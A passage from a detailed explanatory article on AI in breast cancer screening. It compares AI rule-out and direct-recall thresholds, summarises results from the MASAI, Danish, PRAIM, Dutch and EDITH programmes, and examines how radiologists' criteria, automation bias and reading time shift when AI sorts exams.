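The second comparison is much harder to pass where radiologists recall few women. At the Dutch programme's specificity of 98.8%, radiologists clear about 82 healthy women for each one they recall. With the same low threshold, directly recalling more than 0.7% of healthy women would then increase false positives overall. A European programme that wants to use direct recall therefore has to set its high threshold near the very top of the scale.

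Agreement between the AI and the radiologist makes a net gain in detected cancers less likely, because it reduces the gain in the high band more than the loss in the low band. It can turn an expected net gain into a net loss. For the San Francisco mammograms, with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.50, the expected result under independence was a net gain of about 26 cancers, but the actual result was a net loss of 13.

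If a pair of thresholds passes one comparison and fails the other, the choice again depends on how many false positives a programme will accept to find one more cancer.

A programme can also apply either rule less strictly. Suppose the high band is reviewed by the reader from the earlier example, who accepts two thirds of the flagged cancers and a quarter of the false alarms. With the correlated figures, the net gain is then only 0.3 cancers, but the programme avoids 297 false positives instead of 111.

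In a double-reading programme, one reader can still read each low-scoring exam. This limits the missed cancers to those that only the second reader would have caught, and limits the saving to half of all readings. GEMINI's simulated main workflow took a roughly similar, less drastic approach at both the low and high thresholds.

### What programmes let the AI decide

No programme has yet run the strict version on patients. Researchers have simulated it on past exams, but the live programmes had at least one radiologist read every exam. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the thresholds for several of these designs. The table compares them with two more recent ones, a Dutch simulation and the British trial EDITH.

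| Design | Low scores | High scores | Decided by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (trial) | One reader for scores 1 to 9 | Two readers for score 10 | Nothing |
| Capital Region of Denmark (routine use) | One reader for scores up to 5, later up to 7 | Two readers for all other scores | Nothing |
| PRAIM, Germany (routine use) | Two readers, who can see a "normal" tag | Alert to a reader who has called the exam normal | Nothing |
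| EDITH, UK (trial, one of two AI arms) | One reader | Two readers, and always arbitration for very high scores | Nothing |
| Denmark, 2022 (simulation) | No reader for scores below 5 | Recall for scores above 9.989 | Both ends |
| Netherlands, 2025 (simulation) | No reader if the AI is certain | Recall if the AI is certain | Both ends |

### Sweden: one reader for nine women in ten

MASAI is the largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara. Transpara marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist only when the score was 8 to 10.

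The trial also used something close to direct recall for women in the top 1% of scores, which would be about 530 women in the AI arm. Sossavi and colleagues note that recall was the default for these women unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive.

The AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control arm 5.0, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44%. About 90% of exams went to one reader instead of two, which by itself would cut the total workload by 45%.

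The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
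| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met that aim. It did not show that interval cancers fell, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% rise.

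The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not changed, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would have brought sensitivity to about 78%. With about 53,000 women in each arm, the AI strategy found roughly 74 more cancers at screening and had roughly 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers would presumably have surfaced at a later screen, after the two years of follow-up, or never.

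Dropping the second reader for nine exams in ten led to few missed cancers, probably because the AI gave most cancers its top score and so sent them to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 of a commercial system, apparently the one MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. If the AI scored Swedish cancers similarly, about 0.65 per 1,000 women had a cancer that double reading would have found but that went to a single reader. The second reader in the Dutch study found 12% of detected cancers. The share is probably higher among low-scoring cancers, because in AITIC ten of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. If single reading missed 12% to 50% of the low-scoring cancers, the loss would be 0.1 to 0.3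 cancers per 1,000 women, while the observed net gain was 1.4.

### Denmark: before and after

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compares women screened before and after the Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI across its whole screening programme in November 2021. After the change, one senior radiologist read each exam with a low AI score, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

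| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False-positive rate | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 women | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 33.6% |

Readings fell by 33.5%, which means that two thirds of exams went to one reader.

The 18% rise in detection is weaker evidence for the AI than it looks, because women had also gone longer since their previous screen. The median gap was 845 days before the change and 993 days after it, an increase of 17.5%. If new cancers become visible at a steady rate, the longer gap could explain much of the rise in detection. It cannot explain the drop in false positives, which is the firmer result.

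Non-invasive cancers made up about half of the increase, although they were a small share of the total. Their rate rose by about 60%, from 1.05 to 1.68 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose by 11%.

### Germany: a tag and an alert

PRAIM used both thresholds, but two radiologists still read every exam, and each chose whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged exams with low scores as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist called an exam with a very high score normal, the software showed its "safety net", the prompt described earlier, which marked the suspicious area.

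*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* counts what happened to the alerts among 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the software:

- The score was high enough for an alert in 3,959 exams (1.5%).
- Radiologists had called 2,233 of these normal and saw the alert.
- They accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%.
- The consensus conference recalled 541 of these women.
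- Of the women recalled, 204 had cancer.

PRAIM found one cancer for every 11 alerts, with 1.7 false positives per cancer, compared with 86 to 122 reviews and 3.5 to 13.9 false positives per cancer in the second-look studies. PRAIM's threshold was stricter, so each alert was more likely to be right. The comparison also favors PRAIM because its alerts went to one reader who had called the exam normal, while the second-look studies counted only exams that the full ordinary reading had passed as normal. The paper states that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each exam and may have caught some of them.

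At the low end, the radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, and those exams also led to 1,885 false positives. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read any tagged exam:

| Change from double reading without AI | As run | Tagged exams unread |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recall rate | −2.5% | −15.0% |

This version resembles the full three-band design, with a second look at exams in the top band. It would save about 15,500 readings for each of the 20 cancers lost, compared with 3,600 in AITIC. The true loss may be larger, because radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the AI rated normal. At that rate, they would have found 36 among the tagged exams. Even that loss would be small compared with the 204 cancers found as a result of alerts.

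The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of readings saved. Tagged exams took a mean of 39 seconds to read and untagged exams 67 seconds, so the 59% of exams with a tag took up about 46% of the reading time.

PRAIM's comparison between its two groups calls for more caution than its alert counts. Some radiologists read the tagged exams with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After the researchers changed their analysis plan and weighted the exams to correct for this habit, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. Placebo and sensitivity analyses supported the correction, but the size of the gain depends on it. As in Denmark, detection of carcinoma in situ rose much more than detection of invasive cancer (68% against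 8%), and the researchers could not exclude chance as the cause of the rise in invasive cancers.

### When the AI decides at both ends

The 2022 Danish simulation mentioned earlier, which cut readings by 62.6% on 114,421 past exams, came closest to the strict design. Two radiologists read the exams that scored between the thresholds. The upper threshold was very high, 9.989 out of 10, which is consistent with Denmark's low recall rate.

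A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom instead let the AI decide on its own, whether the result was normal or a recall, only when it was certain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their system, which produced a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty for each exam. Two radiologists read the uncertain exams as usual.

The team tried several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the probability is one half and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A limit on entropy therefore sends cases with middle probabilities to radiologists, much like a low and a high threshold.

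The researchers had 41,469 exams from Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018. They set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half:

| | Hybrid reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 61.9% | 100% |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The AI decided 38.1% of exams. The cancer rate among these exams was 9.8 per 1,000, slightly above the 8.6 per 1,000 among the rest. The AI's AUC was 0.96 when its prediction was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Among the exams it decided, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists.

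Verboom said that the AI would make the decision to recall "19% of women". This can only mean 19% of the women recalled, or about 4.5 in every 1,000 screened. Based on the reported rates, about 3.2 of those 4.5 would have had cancer. That is about 70% of the women the AI would have recalled directly, compared with about 28% of those recalled by double reading.

Verboom reported that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the exams the AI flags for recall. These exams are fewer than 0.5% of the total, so the share that radiologists read would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. Nearly all of the workload saving comes from the low-scoring exams, which radiologists still would not read.

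The test half contained only about 166 cancers found at screening, too few to show that the two strategies are equally good. If the AI would have recalled a woman but the radiologists did not, researchers could learn whether she had cancer only from later diagnoses.

### Separating the rule from the marks

The simulations test a combination rule by itself, because the radiologists' decisions were already on file and the AI's output could not influence them. In MASAI, the Danish programme and AITIC, however, the score determined how many people read an exam, and the same software also helped them read it.

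If MASAI's radiologists had made the same decisions with AI as without it, allocating readers by score could have saved work but could not have raised detection. Examinations with a score of 10 had two readers, as in the control arm, and one reader for the other scores could not have found more cancers than two. The extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 must therefore have come from the marks, from the radiologists' knowledge of the score, or from the default recall of the top 1%. The same reasoning applies to the Danish programme, apart from the effect of the longer wait between screens.

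The trial cannot show how much each of those causes contributed to the gain. Lauritzen's team had the same problem and, according to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, planned to measure the separate effects of sorting exams, supporting readers' decisions and giving access to earlier screens.

Two live studies show the effect of the high threshold more clearly. In ScreenTrustCAD, as Lehnen and colleagues note, radiologists did not know the AI's result when they read the exams. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a decision. The extra cancers in both studies came from a flag added to a finished reading, which is what the rule-in formula describes.

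Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies that sorted exams by score and found 11% fewer recalls than with double reading, with cancer detection unchanged. The pool includes both MASAI, where people read every exam, and simulations in which the AI cleared or recalled women alone, so the result doesn't separate the two approaches. Of the 13 studies in the whole review, 11 were not prospective, so the pooled result mostly describes rules applied to past decisions.

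The British EDITH trial may help. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4 that the health service had begun recruiting. The trial is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each clinic day will follow one of three methods: standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or the sorting by score shown in the table above.

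In the sorting arm, radiologists will know the AI's result before they read, so that arm will again combine the effect of the rule with the effect of the AI's result on the reader. In the replacement arm, a human expert will read first, followed by the AI. The investigators will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a difference taken from MASAI, and will tolerate at most two extra recalls per 1,000. They will analyse detection and recall at the end of the four-year trial, and interval cancers only after a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

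## How radiologists change when AI has sorted the exams

The formulas and most of the simulations assume that a radiologist decides each exam the same way whether or not an AI has sorted the list. In the AITIC trial, radiologists decided differently when AI had sorted the exams. If they had decided as usual, leaving two thirds of the exams unread could only have lowered the recall rate, but it rose by 14.8%.

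### More cancers on the list

In the invented example, the radiologist working alone reads 10,000 exams, 80 of them with cancer. After rule-out she reads 4,044, of which 76 have cancer, so the prevalence on her list rises from 0.80% to 1.88%. The odds of cancer rise by a factor of 2.4, the AI's positive likelihood ratio (0.95 ÷ 0.40).

Signal detection theory predicts how a radiologist should respond when AI has sorted the exams. It treats her ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue separately from her readiness to recall a woman. Suppose each exam gives her some level of suspicion. Among healthy women, these levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among women with cancer, they follow the same curve shifted up by d′. The radiologist recalls a woman when the level exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%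 imply a d′ of 2.44 and a criterion of 1.41.

A radiologist's skill, measured by d′, fixes her ROC curve, and her criterion, or threshold, fixes her place on it. If she lowers the criterion, she finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, although her skill is the same. Mastrianni and colleagues note that radiologists' thresholds vary with prevalence and with the costs and benefits they perceive.

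If the odds of cancer rise by a factor of k, and the radiologist still considers a missed cancer as bad as the same number of false alarms, her best criterion falls by ln(k) ÷ d′, which is 0.35 standard deviations here. The table shows the results of this full shift and two others, assuming that the AI and the radiologist are independent.

| | Criterion lowered by | Sensitivity on the exams she reads | False-positive fraction on those exams | Cancers found | False positives |
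|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 85% | 8% | 68 | 794 |
| Rule-out, no change | 0 | 85% | 8% | 64.6 | 317 |
| Rule-out, lost cancers recovered | 0.22 | 89.5% | 11.7% | 68 | 465 |
| Rule-out, full adjustment | 0.35 | 91.8% | 14.7% | 69.8 | 582 |
| Rule-out, all avoided false positives back | 0.56 | 94.5% | 20% | 71.8 | 794 |

A shift of 0.22 therefore cancels the loss of cancers and still avoids 329 false positives. To make that shift, the radiologist has to find 30% of the cancers in the retained exams that she would otherwise have missed, the same share that Bernstein and colleagues assumed for their adjusted false omission rate. With the correlations of 0.5 and 0.2, she has to find only 20%.

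The possible gain is smaller in the San Francisco exams, because selecting exams with Mirai at a threshold of 0.05 raises the odds of cancer only 1.5-fold. By the same method, full adjustment would bring the radiologists back to 716 cancers, the number they found alone, with about 9,000 false positives instead of 9,176. Nearly all the benefit would then be the 36% of readings saved.

Direct recall has the opposite effect. Once the programme has recalled the women with the highest scores, the radiologist reads 9,654 exams with 32 cancers among them, a prevalence of 0.33%. If she adjusted fully, she would become stricter, and her sensitivity on these exams would fall to 75%. The programme would then find 72 cancers instead of the 75.2 calculated earlier, with 668 false positives instead of 1,067. The gain in cancers found would disappear only if her sensitivity on these exams fell to 62.5%.

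### Experiments with prevalence

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews laboratory studies in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a US hospital's normal screening list over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the added mammograms as ordinary patients' exams, and six of them later read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

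The two arms differed in more than prevalence, since the readers in the session knew that no patient depended on them. The change was also small. Going from 1% to 50% prevalence multiplies the odds of cancer 99-fold, and full adjustment would lower the criterion by about 3 standard deviations, but the measured error rates imply a fall of about 0.4. If the hypothetical radiologist responded in the same proportion to a 2.4-fold rise, she would recover only about one of the 3.4 cancers lost to rule-out.

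Jeremy Wolfe, one of the three, argued in an editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study* that removing half the exams only doubles a prevalence of 0.4%. For him, the important question is whether radiologists behave as if prevalence had risen much further.

Radiologists may not notice that AI sorting has changed the proportion of abnormal exams they read. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted their criteria only when they were told whether their answers were right. Screening radiologists get quick feedback on their false alarms but learn about their misses slowly, if ever.

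*How one block of trials influences the next* attributes the prevalence effect largely to a criterion shift, but also to people giving up searching sooner when targets are rare. A list with a higher proportion of cancers might therefore improve detection without a matching rise in false alarms. One laboratory attempt to exploit this failed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants found more targets when researchers added fake ones to a simulated screening task, but false alarms almost tripled in the second experiment.

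Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested high prevalence and AI support together. They took 758 Stockholm screening exams, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists double-read the exams and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial system's scores and marks. The researchers did not tell the radiologists how many exams had cancer.

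| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half the exams with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half the exams with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any consensus discussion | 69% | 96% |

The researchers attribute the first change to a criterion shift as readers sensed how common cancer was, but that can explain only part of it. On the curve implied by the original results, a sensitivity of 81% would come with a false-positive fraction of about 6%, but the study radiologists' fraction was 33%. They also had no earlier mammograms, which GEMINI's reviewers cited most often as their reason for dismissing a flag, and they were not the original readers of the exams.

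With AI, the radiologists moved towards the AI's operating point. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. When rule-out is combined with AI support, the higher proportion of cancers on the list therefore encourages radiologists to recall more, but the AI's threshold may lead them to recall less.

AITIC's retained list was about as enriched as the one in the example, with a cancer in 2.1% of exams compared with 0.8% overall. Its radiologists needed to find 6% more cancers among those exams to make up for the 11 cancers in exams that nobody read, and they found 22% more. Judging by the Boston experiment, higher prevalence alone would not have produced such a large increase, so the AI's marks or scores probably accounted for much of it.

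### When the AI marks nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In screening, its more dangerous form is false reassurance, in which the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist looks less carefully.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes paused slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that viewing behaviour did not change when the AI's suggestions were right.

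The size of the fall was estimated from only 14 cancers, which the researchers chose because the AI had missed them. Such cancers are much rarer in a real clinic. But Al-Bazzaz's study found a change in the same direction. After seeing the AI's result, the first reader changed 66 readings from positive to negative and the second reader changed 102. Of those 168 changes, 57 were for women with cancer. The readers dismissed subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, more readily than obvious ones.

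Rule-out cannot cause false reassurance on the exams it removes, because nobody reads them. It can happen on retained exams if the radiologist sees the AI's marks. If a tenth of the 76 retained cancers in the example had no mark, and her sensitivity on them fell by 32 percentage points, as in the English study, she would miss another 2.4 cancers, raising the loss from 3.4 to 5.8. Some of the 13 cancers that AITIC's radiologists missed when reading with AI support may be cases of false reassurance, but two readings of the same exams always differ somewhat.

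For rule-in, the harm depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. The high-threshold AI in the example leaves 32 cancers unflagged. If the radiologist knew which exams were unflagged and her sensitivity on them fell from 85% to 62.5%, the programme would lose all the gain from direct recall. With the correlations of 0.5 and 0.2, her sensitivity on these exams starts at 73%, and a fall of 11 points would erase the gain. Both falls are smaller than the one the English readers showed. GEMINI and ScreenTrustCAD avoided the problem by hiding the AI's result from the readers until they had finished.

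A radiologist may still search less carefully if she knows that software will check her reading afterwards. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected the software to show marks afterwards covered less of the image on their first look than readers with no software. In the example, where the reviewer accepts two thirds of the flagged cancers, the gain from the second look disappears if the sensitivity of the first reading falls from 85% to 75%. With the more realistic correlations, a fall to about 80% cancels the gain.

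In Kunar's own experiments, however, untrained students searched mammograms on which software marks were sometimes wrong or missing. They missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared after their own search than when the marks appeared with the image, and false alarms did not rise. When the students could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them in only 34% of trials.

Another approach is to tell the radiologist when an AI result is uncertain. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented in December 2026, that labels each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and above 90% with the labels. The negative predictive value without AI was 66.4%, so the test set must have contained a high proportion of cancers. The researchers want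 larger studies.

### When the AI flags a healthy woman

Radiologists can also accept flags that are wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

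| Readers' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study measured the exact category radiologists assigned, not whether they recalled the patient, and the researchers made up the AI's suggestions. These were confidently wrong on 30% of exams, an error rate that would make a real AI a poor product.

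Experience also affected how readers responded to AI errors on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

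These results matter most for the second look, where the reviewer sees only flagged exams. Even there, accepting too many flags can hardly cancel the gain at the American exchange rate of 162 false alarms per extra cancer found. The reviewer in the example finds 4.8 extra cancers, so accepting all 274 false flags would add only 57 false alarms for each one. In a programme that tolerated 20 false alarms per extra cancer, the benefit would be lost if she accepted more than 35% of the false flags.

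Experienced screening readers may err in the opposite direction. In the English eye-tracking study, specificity on the AI's false alarms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One reason could be that the software showed every mark scoring 10 or more out of 100, and a low score can reassure a reader about a spot that had worried her. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the marks on a healthy woman's mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

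Readers also check an AI's work more critically than each other's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, sometimes a human and sometimes an AI. Their odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks.

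Repeated false alarms could strengthen this scepticism until the reviewer dismisses flags by habit. GEMINI's reviewers recalled 4% of flagged women and found one cancer for every 122 flags, close to the rate of one in 125 among all exams in the invented example. In PRAIM, 24% of alerts ended in a recall, and one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Readers who adjust to prevalence would show this difference in recall rates even without fatigue. None of the controlled studies above followed the same readers for months to see whether they dismissed more flags as false alarms accumulated.

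If radiologists dismiss the AI's flags, the second look adds, at worst, no benefit. A stricter threshold limits dismissals because more of the flags are correct.

### Reading time

At PRAIM's mean reading times, leaving 59% of exams unread would save only about 46% of reading time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reports median reading times of 16 seconds for exams that the software tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unclassified exams and 99 seconds for those with an alert. The tag itself may explain part of the difference, since radiologists may read faster when they expect a normal exam.

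Rule-out removes almost the same share of exams in the invented example. It would save no time if each retained exam took 86% longer than it had before.

Expectation alone can have an effect of about that size. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues. In each, 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. When the researchers said that 9 were abnormal, readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image. When they said that 22 were abnormal, readers spent 17 to 18 seconds. Rule-out raises the prevalence far less than that, but a label such as "high risk" could make a reader expect much more cancer than there is.

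Evidence on how the AI's marks affect reading time is mixed. The English readers took a median of 25 seconds for exams with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The Dutch eye-tracking study described in Hall's 2025 article found no significant difference, with readers taking about 30 seconds with or without AI. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, but the readers always read the exams without AI first.

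Reading is only part of radiologists' work in screening. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated how much radiologist time Norway's screening programme used in 2024. They rounded the mean measured reading time of 41 seconds up to a minute and allowed an hour to assess each recalled woman. By this calculation, reading took 6.5 person-years, consensus meetings 2.9 and recall assessments 6.2. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years, but a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel that saving.

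A criterion shift can therefore add more work than rule-out saves in reading time. At those rates, avoiding 5,956 readings in the invented example saves 99 hours. A radiologist who fully adjusts to the richer list makes 270 more recalls than one who does not change, which adds 270 hours. The programme still takes less time than the radiologist working alone, because it has 210 fewer recalls.

### Which studies can detect the changes

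| Design | Example | What it shows about radiologists' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on old decisions | San Francisco | Nothing, because the decisions are fixed |
| Reader study with many cancers | Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Direction of change, but probably not its size in a clinic |
| Live reading with the AI result hidden until the end | GEMINI | Response to flags, but not to a sorted list |
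| Paired trial | AITIC | Combined effect of sorting and AI support |
| Randomised trial | MASAI | Combined effect, including on interval cancers |
| Before-and-after comparison | Capital Region of Denmark | Combined effect, mixed with other changes over time |

A weakness of AITIC's paired design is that every woman also had a standard double reading, so the radiologists using AI knew that other people would see the same exams. They might be more or less cautious if nobody else were going to see them.

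MASAI avoids this because each woman had only one kind of reading. But neither MASAI nor the Danish comparison can separate the effect of the sorted list from that of the marks. A trial could do so by giving two groups of radiologists the same sorted list, with marks for only one group.

A programme that already uses rule-out could measure the criterion directly with the method used in Boston. It would hide a few known cancers and known normal exams among the retained ones, and compare the results with those for the same exams in an unsorted list. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases routinely as a quality check. Fifty cancers would be enough to detect a change as large as the one they found, from 30% missed to 12%. Reliably detecting the shift that cancels rule-out's loss in the example, from 15% missed to 10.5%, would take several hundred cancers.
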